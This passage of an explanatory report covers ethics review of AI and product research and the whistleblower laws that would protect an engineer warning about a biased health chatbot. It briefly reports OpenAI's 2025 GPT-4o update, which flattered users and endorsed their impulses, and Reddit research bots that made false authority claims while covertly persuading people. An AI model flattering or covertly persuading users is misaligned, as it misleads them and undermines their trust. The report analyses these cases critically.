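Later studies weaken the claim that this kind of research can't use consent. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information, and a monitoring system alerted the researchers to unsafe exchanges. The review offices at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had approval from an Oxford ethics committee and from a Research Assurance Board at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its participants consented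 to the study but didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People who know they are in a study may be more guarded than forum users, so these designs can't answer every question the Zurich team asked.

### OpenAI's over-flattering update

Companies test their models constantly, and their testers can notice problems that the main measurements miss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

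Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable results. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

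The company listened to the testers' doubts but didn't have to act on them. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone silenced the testers. The test results that conflicted with those doubts were also weaker evidence than they looked, since people often enjoy flattery and a test of what users like would tend to reward it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

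OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It can't stop a launch whenever a tester has a bad feeling, because testers will often disagree and sometimes be wrong. But a company could require a specific test whenever two testers independently report the same unease, which in this case would have meant measuring flattery before release.

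The chatbot engineer's 18-point gap is far stronger evidence than a feeling. But an A/B test could still make the health chatbot look excellent, because users may rate its advice before they learn it was wrong. For example, a woman having a heart attack may give five stars to an answer that tells her to rest.

### Allegations that Meta suppressed its own research

Objectors need evidence, and a company can keep it from being gathered by controlling what its researchers may study. In September 2025, six current and former researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleged that Meta had done this with research on children's safety in virtual reality. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies after Congress began scrutinising the company in 2021.

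Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) reports that Sattizahn said Meta had chosen to "bury evidence of users' negative experiences". A letter to Meta published by Senator Blackburn's office cites documents from the whistleblowers and alleges that Meta used attorney-client privilege to conceal research and required staff to destroy data. Researchers surveying teenagers reportedly couldn't ask anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

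Meta denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by TechYes, its spokesperson Dani Lever said the whistleblowers had cherry-picked examples "to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She added that the company had approved nearly 180 studies at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, on social issues including youth safety and well-being.

The figure of 180 leaves out how many studies the lawyers refused and what they removed from the ones they approved, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The whistleblowers' examples don't show how common such interference was either. Some legal caution would be normal, since US law restricts collecting personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. An outside reviewer who could read every proposal, with the lawyers' changes and reasons, could tell whether the lawyers were being cautious or hiding something.

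Facebook's 2014 reforms and these allegations both involve staff checking research before it starts. An ethics reviewer is supposed to consider how a study could harm the people in it, while a company lawyer also has to consider how the findings could harm the company. If one office does both jobs, a researcher may never learn which concern led it to reject their study.

### Substitutes for an IRB

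Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed an alternative in 2013, before the Facebook study appeared. Companies would set up consumer subject review boards, small in-house committees with varied expertise that would check studies of customers against principles fixed in advance. He suggested that regulators might eventually offer a safe harbour to companies whose boards were robust and open enough. According to *Beyond IRBs* (Gray, 2015), Calo returned to the problem of incentives in a speech two years later, asking how companies could learn from criticisms of IRBs while keeping their strengths. Some companies acted without a legal incentive. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes an ethics framework and submission system that Microsoft Research built for its own studies.

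Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers the long-range effects of research that the Common Rule leaves out. Researchers seeking money from a participating grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields discusses the plan with them, and the university withholds the money until the process is complete.

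*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, evaluated the review's first year, when it was run in partnership with a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers who responded, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging their own projects, and a change in design doesn't prove that a project became safer. But the results suggest that a review can influence projects without alienating researchers.

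Google tried both an internal review and an outside council. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on "sensitive topics" such as face analysis or race. In at least three cases, it had asked them not to portray its technology negatively. Google wrote in internal guidance that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The Reuters report came weeks after the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Gebru said she was fired and Google said she resigned, according to Brown's *Ex-Google researcher*.

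In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise on difficult uses of AI. It dissolved the council nine days later, after more than 2,000 employees objected to one of the members and before the council had reviewed any projects.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer. In 2019 Axon took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Axon later dropped its decision against facial recognition, and police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras with the technology in December 2025.

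| Review | Who decides | When it happens | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US university IRB | Mostly insiders, with at least one outsider | Before the study, then during it | Yes |
| Facebook's group in 2016 | Five employees | Before sensitive research | Yes, under the company's own rules |
| Calo's proposed boards | Company staff | Before studies of customers | Only if the company agrees |
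| Stanford's review | Academics outside the project | Before the grant money arrives | It can hold up the money |
| Google's "sensitive topics" review | Company staff, including lawyers | Before research or publication | In practice, yes |
| Google's outside council | Outside experts | Never began | No |
| Axon's ethics board | Outside experts | Before some products | No, but resignations led to a pause |

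In the company schemes, insiders could stop work, but outsiders could only advise. Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021), in *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, cite reports that technology companies have overruled or dismantled their ethics boards, and note that decisions that would reduce a company's profits may be hard to justify internally. In October 2025, OpenAI appointed eight outside experts to a council on well-being and AI, but the company still makes the decisions.

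Stanford's arrangement suggests a way to give reviewers power without giving them control of the company. A developer could hold back a product's launch budget until a panel with outside members had finished its review. Executives could still overrule the panel, but they would have to do so openly instead of ignoring it.

### Is review slow, captured or a form of censorship?

A company that tests new features every day can't send each test to a committee, but a trained employee can screen them all and refer a few to a panel. Suppose the company runs 10,000 tests a year and each screening takes ten minutes. Screening would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. If 2% of the tests go to a panel of five people who each spend three hours per test, the panel would need another 3,000 hours, or less than two more full-time jobs. For a large developer this is a small expense. Delay is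 a bigger problem, but the company can limit it by giving the panel a deadline.

A review that covers only experiments could also discourage testing. In 16 studies published in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company could avoid both these objections and the review by launching a product untested. Launching a product like the health chatbot should therefore require a review, even without an experiment.

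Capture is harder to prevent, because whoever pays the reviewers can replace them. Outside reviewers don't always solve the problem. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office submitted a fake surgical study to three commercial IRBs, which charge fees for their reviews. Two rejected it and one approved it. Fixed terms, published reasons for decisions and a ban on dismissing members over them would better protect company reviewers. Axon's board members had enough public standing for their resignations to matter, but a panel can use this form of protest only once.

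Some critics consider IRBs a form of censorship, because officials can stop research before anyone has seen its results. The federal government has partly accepted this criticism by excluding oral history, journalism and similar work about specific individuals from the current Common Rule. The risk of censorship is greater at a company, because the research might embarrass the reviewers' employer. In the Zurich dispute, the moderators wanted the university to block publication as a deterrent, but the ethics committee said it had no power to do so and that the findings were too important to suppress.

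Limiting what the reviewers can refuse would answer much of this objection. A panel should be able to stop a company from exposing people to a new risk, but not stop an employee from measuring harm that the product may already be causing, unless the measurement would endanger people or their privacy. Under that rule, a panel could have refused Facebook's changes to the News Feed but not a properly run survey asking teenagers about body image.

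Jaidka and Ahmed found authority claims in nearly all the Reddit bots' comments, and argue that labelling AI accounts wouldn't be enough without audits of how the systems build credibility. A reviewer could also check whether the health chatbot sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Reviewing the health chatbot

With 42 days until launch, the chatbot company could review the engineer's concern as follows.

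1. By day 3, a trained screener reads the engineer's one-page report. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the case goes to a panel.
2. By day 7, the company appoints five people from outside the launch team, including an emergency doctor, a statistician and someone who represents patients. At least two don't work for the company. They sign confidentiality agreements that let the engineer show them the results and let them keep a copy of their own decision.
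3. On day 10, the panel questions the engineer and the manager separately, then together.
4. By day 14, it sends a written decision to both of them and to the executive who approves launches.

The panel would first test the manager's argument that an update can fix the problem later. Suppose the update takes four weeks, and in that time 500 women and 500 men use the chatbot while having a heart attack. At the rates in the test, it would fail to send 150 of the women and 60 of the men to emergency care. If it failed women at the same rate as men, it would send 90 more women to emergency care.

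The manager also argues that the chatbot is better than no advice, but that depends on what these women would do without it. If they all follow its advice, 70% will go to emergency care, so the chatbot helps them overall only if fewer than 70% would have gone anyway. Neither the engineer nor the manager knows how many would have gone, and the panel should ask for the best available estimate before accepting the argument.

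It could then consider the temporary rule of sending everyone with possible heart-attack symptoms to emergency care. If another 2,000 users have such symptoms for harmless reasons, the rule would reach the 210 patients the chatbot would have missed and cause at most 2,000 unnecessary trips, or about ten for each of those patients. The emergency doctor can say whether hospitals would accept that, and the patient representative can say whether users would.

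A reasonable decision would let the company launch on the planned date with the temporary rule in place. The company would have 28 days to improve and retest the model. With 400 cases for each sex, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points if both rates were near 88%, so another 18-point gap would be obvious. The panel would need to see the new results before the company removed the rule. The panel should also forbid any A/B test that gives some users the version without the rule, since the company already knows it misses more heart attacks.

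The executive could reject the decision, but would have to explain why in writing to the board. If the company won't create a panel, the engineer can ask for one doctor and one statistician from outside the team to answer the same questions within a week. A manager who believes the test was unfair has a reason to agree, because the statistician might confirm it.

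## Going outside the company: which disclosures the law protects

If the company won't let even one doctor and one statistician check the results, the chatbot engineer may decide to take the results to someone outside. Legal protection depends on who is speaking, what they report, who receives the report, and how good their reasons are for believing it. The law usually doesn't protect a disclosure that fails on any of these four points, however important it is.

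Most laws require the person reporting to have a reasonable belief, meaning that someone with the same information could sensibly reach the same conclusion, even if it turns out to be wrong. The engineer has a good basis for a report, with 100 test cases for each sex and a gap too large to be explained by chance. A tester who had seen a single bad answer might not have enough.

These are the main laws in force in December 2026:

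| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Reasonable cause |
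| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of a law or regulation | Government agencies, public inquiries, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reasonable belief |
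| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | Good-faith belief |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reasonable belief |
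| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Employees who report to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC | Reasonable belief |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (AI Act breaches since August 2026) | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Employer or public authority; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and cover-ups of these | Employer, lawyer or listed regulator; others on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief, with more required for wider disclosures |

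### California's frontier AI law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A firm that builds a health chatbot on someone else's model probably isn't one. However, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law, which uses the same threshold, covers them.

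Even at a frontier developer, the engineer would have to be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over the model. A member of the catastrophic-risk team would qualify, but an engineer who checks medical advice may not.

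The chatbot's main problem is the subject of the report. SB 53 protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
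- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Advice that fails women more often than men does none of these things. In the earlier four-week example, the chatbot failed to send 210 people with heart attacks to emergency care. Even if more than 50 of them died, the deaths would result from separate conversations over a month. A lawyer who persuaded a court to treat them as one incident would still have to show that the chatbot had helped with a weapon, committed a crime without human supervision or escaped control.

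The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so this part of SB 53 would not protect an American employee for objecting to Google's Pentagon agreement, as Liguori did in Britain.

Covered employees can also report a breach of the transparency rules without having to predict a disaster. A developer breaks these rules if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also break them if they fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. The 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had suggested protecting people who report that a company broke its own safety policy, even if it broke no law. SB 53 does part of this by making some breaches of a company's own safety policy illegal.

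Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response, and officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except for anyone a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be covered by the ban on retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have used the channel correctly and still lack protection if the company identifies them.

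Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests, but the attorney general may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual anonymised summary of the reports, which should be the first official indication of how much employees use the law.

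Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature confirms that one amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves out people who may test a model for months through a staffing firm. "Illusion" is a fair description of what the law gives contractors, but it is too strong for covered employees, who gain a right to sue.

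### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees outside SB 53's definition when they report suspected violations of law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right, including for reports of violations of SB 53 itself. A sales employee is therefore protected when reporting that a developer misled the public about catastrophic risk, but has no similar protection for reporting that a lawful model is dangerous.

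In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that a report can qualify for legal protection even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This helps the chatbot engineer, whose manager has seen the figures, but the engineer still has to identify a law that the chatbot may break.

Sex discrimination is an obvious candidate, but California's main law against discrimination by businesses generally requires intent, and a gap in test results doesn't show that anyone wanted women to get worse advice. Advertising law is a stronger candidate if the company plans to promise everyone equal accuracy. Software that tells patients how to respond to symptoms may also count as a medical device, and selling some devices without the Food and Drug Administration's permission is illegal.

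Timing is another difficulty. The launch is six weeks away, so a court might decide that the engineer had warned about a future violation instead of reporting an existing one. A lawyer could check whether the company has already broken the law, for example in claims to early customers.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's frontier AI law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Cooley reports that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but that the March 2026 amendments removed this section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents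 to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

New York's general whistleblower law is much more useful. Since amendments that took effect in 2022, section 740 of the Labor Law has covered individual contractors as well as current and former employees. They can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. They must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before contacting a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, expected the amendments to lead to significantly more claims.

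If the chatbot engineer worked in New York, the finding that the chatbot fails 30 of every 100 women with heart-attack symptoms would be good evidence of such a danger. The company could reply that an unreleased product endangers nobody yet, and a court might accept that argument. But a whistleblower law would do little to protect patients if it applied only after some had died.

Illinois already protects similar reports under its Whistleblower Act. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds rights for staff at frontier developers from 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions of covered employee and catastrophic risk, so the new rights would not help the chatbot engineer, though the Whistleblower Act might.

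Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents SB 315's anonymous channel and monthly updates as going beyond California's approach, but California's SB 53 already requires both. SB 315 is weaker in one respect, because it creates no right to sue and sets no fine for retaliation. An employee would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead.

SB 315 strengthens that older Act by banning retaliation against any employee who discloses a breach of the new AI law in good faith. The ban doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might protect a disclosure to a journalist, but no court can have ruled on this yet. SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports made under "Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rights are in Section 20. An employee worried about exposure should ask the attorney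 general's office how it will treat a report before sending one.

Which state's employment law applies generally depends on where someone works, so the California engineer can't rely on Illinois law. A colleague in Chicago who worked on the same chatbot could have protection that the engineer lacks.

Connecticut's frontier whistleblower rules took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), they use the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. Employees can report activity that creates a specific and serious danger to the public "due to a catastrophic risk" (quoted in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*). Holland & Knight (2026) add that developers must investigate such reports and take immediate action to eliminate dangers. California requires companies to provide updates on their response but doesn't expressly require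 them to remove the danger. Since Connecticut also limits protection to catastrophic risk, the chatbot engineer would be no better protected there than under SB 53.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so California's frontier AI protections could disappear unless Congress preserved or replaced them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill, would create federal protection but has not become law.

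### When securities law applies

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who warn about dangerous AI. Securities law can protect them if the company has misled investors about the danger.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies and of their contractors when they report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act can also protect employees of private companies, since those companies can defraud investors too. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, and that reporting inside the company is not enough. An employee relying on Dodd-Frank therefore needs to contact the SEC before the company retaliates.

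The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a case leads to sanctions above $1 million. In their guide to EU whistleblowing, Koivula and Koch write that the SEC's programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. This total is evidence that reporting outside the company can produce results, though it doesn't show how the SEC would handle a complaint about an AI model.

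The chatbot's accuracy gap between men and women wouldn't qualify on its own. If the company had told investors there was no such gap, the engineer would have a better case, especially at a start-up with no other product. At a company the size of Google, the same false claim might be too small to matter to investors.

### The EU Directive and the AI Office

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, volunteers, job applicants and shareholders among those protected, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. EU law must govern the working relationship, but citizenship doesn't matter. A European employee of an American developer can therefore qualify, but usually not if they work in San Francisco under a California contract.

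Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act the same day. Each EU country applies the Directive through its own laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act, so anyone planning a report should check the national rules first.

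A whistleblower can report to the employer, a public authority or both, without waiting for an internal investigation to finish. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers may disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

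If the chatbot engineer worked in Berlin, the AI Act might not be the best basis for a report, because its rules for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2027 at the earliest. The Directive also covers product safety, public health and consumer protection, so a suspected breach of existing medical-device rules could qualify. The Directive includes breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to, which avoids the timing problem in California.

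In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Users without such a connection have a separate complaint tool. A report about the health chatbot would probably go to a national authority instead, unless the chatbot's maker had also built the underlying model.

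The tool works as follows, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*:

1. The office confirms receipt within seven working days.
2. Within 14 working days, it says whether it can handle the case.
3. It reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Fourteen working days is nearly half of the engineer's six weeks. Even a quick referral wouldn't guarantee a decision before launch.

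AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which contributed to the channel's policies, adds that it can't verify how these protections work in practice.

People outside the EU can also use the tool, but they don't gain EU protection from retaliation. A Californian's main safeguard is anonymity, which is hard to keep if only six people have seen the evidence. AIWI notes that a US employee might also qualify for SEC protection if the company materially misled shareholders, but the employee would have to report to the SEC separately.

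Koivula and Koch expect employees to be best protected if they report through national authorities, which can refer cases to EU bodies. An employee who fears dismissal might therefore start with the national authority, while one who cares most about technical expertise might prefer the AI Office.

### UK law

British law suits the chatbot case better than any of the frontier AI laws. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a worker's report that someone's health or safety is in danger, or is likely to be, even if nobody has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest, which should be easy to show for a product that many patients will use.

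The law sets stricter conditions for reports made outside the company. A worker who goes to a regulator must choose one from an official list and reasonably believe both that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true. Members of the House of Commons are also on the list. Britain has no general AI regulator, so the right recipient depends on the harm. The Information Commissioner could handle misuse of patients' data, for example, but not a chatbot's poor advice about chest pain.

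A British engineer would therefore have a strong claim to legal protection for raising the gap internally. Reporting it outside the company would take more care, because sending the evidence to the wrong regulator could weaken that protection.

### If a company hides a security failure

The frontier laws fit a different kind of danger much better. Suppose a large Californian developer sells access to a frontier model, and an intruder copies its weights. The company's published safety framework promises constant monitoring of access to the weights, but a security engineer discovers that monitoring was off for two months. Executives decide to tell nobody because they see no sign that the intruder has used the model.

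The engineer probably counts as a covered employee under SB 53, since protecting the weights is part of managing the risk of a critical safety incident. The company's broken promise to monitor access is the easiest thing to report, because a large developer must follow its own framework. If the company still claims to monitor access, that claim may be a second violation.

Reporting a catastrophic danger would be harder. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the theft created a material risk of, for example, someone using the model to build a biological weapon. The company's own tests of how well the model answers questions about weapons might provide the evidence.

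Keeping the theft secret may not break SB 53's incident-reporting rule. The rule requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An employee who also reports the broken framework would therefore be safer than one who reports only the secrecy.

Other people with the same evidence could have less protection. A payroll employee could report the breach of the framework under section 1102.5, but not the catastrophic danger alone. SB 53 would not protect a contractor who ran the monitoring system, and in most cases neither would section 1102.5.

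The security engineer would also have a reasonable case under most of the other laws:

- In New York and Illinois, a stolen model with dangerous abilities could be a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Illinois developers don't have to follow a published framework until 2028, although SB 315's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk starts in 2027.
- In Connecticut, the engineer would need to connect the theft to a catastrophic risk.
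- Under federal securities law, the case would be strong if the company was raising money while hiding the theft of one of its most valuable assets.
- In the EU, Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model with systemic risk as an example of a reportable breach. They are unsure whether the Directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally.
- In Britain, the intrusion is itself a crime, and workers can report crimes that outsiders commit as well as those of their employer.

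These answers assume the same facts arose under each country's or state's law. A California employee can't claim all of these protections by sending the evidence to all of these authorities.

### Regulators, Congress, evaluators and the press

The chatbot engineer might prefer to tell someone who can act quickly or understand the tests, but the choice of recipient affects the engineer's legal protection. For private-sector employees in California, the rules are roughly as follows.

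| Recipient | What they can do | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or attorney general | Demand documents, and often fine the company or take it to court | Yes, if the report meets a law's other conditions |
| Congress | Hold hearings, compel testimony and change the law | Covers evidence of a violation given to an official inquiry; less clear for a private letter |
| Outside evaluator | Test the system and explain the results | Usually none |
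| Press | Investigate and publish | Usually none |

A regulator can act without publishing what it receives, which protects trade secrets and may protect the identity of the person who sent it. It may still move slowly. Wilson Sonsini (2026) report that the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for assessing compliance, so someone who reports a breach to the office should expect it to talk to the company before considering a fine.

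Congress can investigate a practice that breaks no law, so it may be a better place to report a dangerous but legal product. But it can't fine developers or order them to delay a launch without passing new legislation. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly protects reports of shareholder fraud to members of Congress, and New York's section 740 counts Congress as a public body. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" but doesn't define that term, which may not include every congressional office.

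An evaluator such as METR may understand the evidence better than a regulator or politician would. But private evaluators usually depend on the developer for access, and they can't order it to hand over documents or stop a launch. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't include evaluators among the recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures. An employee in a dispute like Korbak's, where OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, would probably have to rely on another law or the company's own policies for protection.

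Illinois may offer such protection. Its Whistleblower Act covers a disclosure to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if the supervisor tells the employer about the disclosure. Evaluators might qualify, though the wording seems better suited to staffing firms and suppliers. A government evaluator might also count as a public authority under some laws. A lawyer should confirm this before an employee sends anything confidential.

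Reporters can publish within days and warn the people affected by a danger. In the United States, a private-sector employee who gives them confidential information usually lacks the protection that would cover the same report to a regulator. Suppose the security engineer reports the theft to California's attorney general on Monday and gives the documents to a newspaper on Friday. The report to the attorney general remains protected, but the company can claim that it dismissed the engineer for going to the newspaper.

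US government employees have more freedom. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act can cover their disclosures to the press about violations or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as long as the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release.

Under the EU Directive, someone can go public, including to the press, if they have reported a breach and the company or authority hasn't responded properly within three months, or up to six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of physical harm. The chatbot engineer in Berlin might meet that test shortly before launch, but Koivula and Koch caution that countries have applied the right to go public differently and often treat it as a last resort.

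The law protects a British worker who goes to the press only if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, acts reasonably in the circumstances, and does not act for personal gain. Selling the story would therefore put that protection at risk, even if it were true. The worker must normally also have told the employer or a listed regulator first, or have a good reason for not doing so, such as a reasonable fear of punishment. The rules are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

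An employee can get advice before choosing whom to tell. Koivula and Koch describe AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. Another service, Psst, stores insiders' accounts of their concerns in encrypted form and can wait to contact an insider until others raise similar concerns. The chatbot engineer could ask Third Opinion how large a gap between men and women would be medically serious, without naming the company or sharing its test results.

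### Whether protection should be narrow or broad

Legislators kept SB 53 narrow to address the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A specific list of dangers also makes it clearer to companies which reports the law protects, and makes employees less likely to present an ordinary product dispute as a public emergency. Limiting who can receive protected reports keeps details of security weaknesses away from people who might misuse them.

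A broader law could also produce more reports than an attorney general's office can assess. If 50 employees complain about a chatbot's tone in the same week that one reports stolen model weights, the report of the theft could be handled late. Sorting reports by urgency would help, but the office would need staff who understand both kinds of problem.

Sayidali and colleagues argue for wider protection because the risks that the *Right to Warn* signatories feared weren't yet illegal. The chatbot is an example of the same problem on a smaller scale, since 210 missed heart attacks would matter to patients whether or not they came from one incident.

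Narrow definitions also make employees answer difficult legal questions before they speak. An engineer may not know whether checking health advice counts as managing a critical safety incident. The employer partly controls the answer because it assigns duties. A company could keep its official safety team small while asking dozens of other engineers to do similar tests, and SB 53 might not protect those engineers.

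New York, Illinois and Britain protect reports of danger without setting a catastrophic-risk threshold. Their laws still require a reasonable or good-faith belief, and they don't let every employee send trade secrets to a newspaper. California could similarly let any employee or contractor report a serious danger to the attorney general while keeping tighter rules for public disclosure. The state would then need to pay for enough experts to read the reports.

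## Recognising and proving retaliation

Even if California protected every serious warning, the chatbot engineer would still have to prove retaliation. Companies rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report, and a company that dismisses a worker who has complained may have a good reason unrelated to the complaint. To prove the motive, the worker usually needs documents that the company holds.

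### Forms of retaliation and the records they leave

Dismissal is the easiest form to recognise. Others can do as much damage over time and leave far less evidence.

| Form | Record it usually leaves | How the employer may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Termination letter, final pay, announcement to colleagues | Misconduct, poor work or job cuts |
| Pressure to resign | Emails, a proposed exit agreement | The worker chose to go |
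| Poor review or smaller bonus | The review, pay records, earlier reviews for comparison | The person's work got worse |
| Lost projects and meetings | Calendar changes, mailing lists, system permissions | The team's needs changed |
| Surveillance | Access logs that only the company can see | Routine security |
| Legal threats | A lawyer's letter | Protecting confidential information |
| Poor references | Usually none | The new employer preferred someone else |

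Contractors and data labellers may get no explanation. The company stops offering them work, and the only record of this is a gap in their payment history.

Surveillance is hard for workers to detect. AIWI reports that Lukasz Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after raising safety concerns at Tesla. It also lists an anonymous disclosure from February 2026 about OpenAI's security team. The team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news. A company may properly trace a leak of trade secrets, but the same search could expose someone who has written to a regulator. The logs would then be evidence that the company knew about that person's report.

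California courts require retaliation to materially affect someone's job, including their prospects for promotion. They can consider a series of small acts together, so six missed meetings, a transfer and a poor review might qualify, though one missed meeting probably wouldn't.

### What a claimant has to show

A retaliation claim usually has four parts: a protected disclosure, the employer's knowledge of it, harm, and a causal link between the disclosure and the harm.

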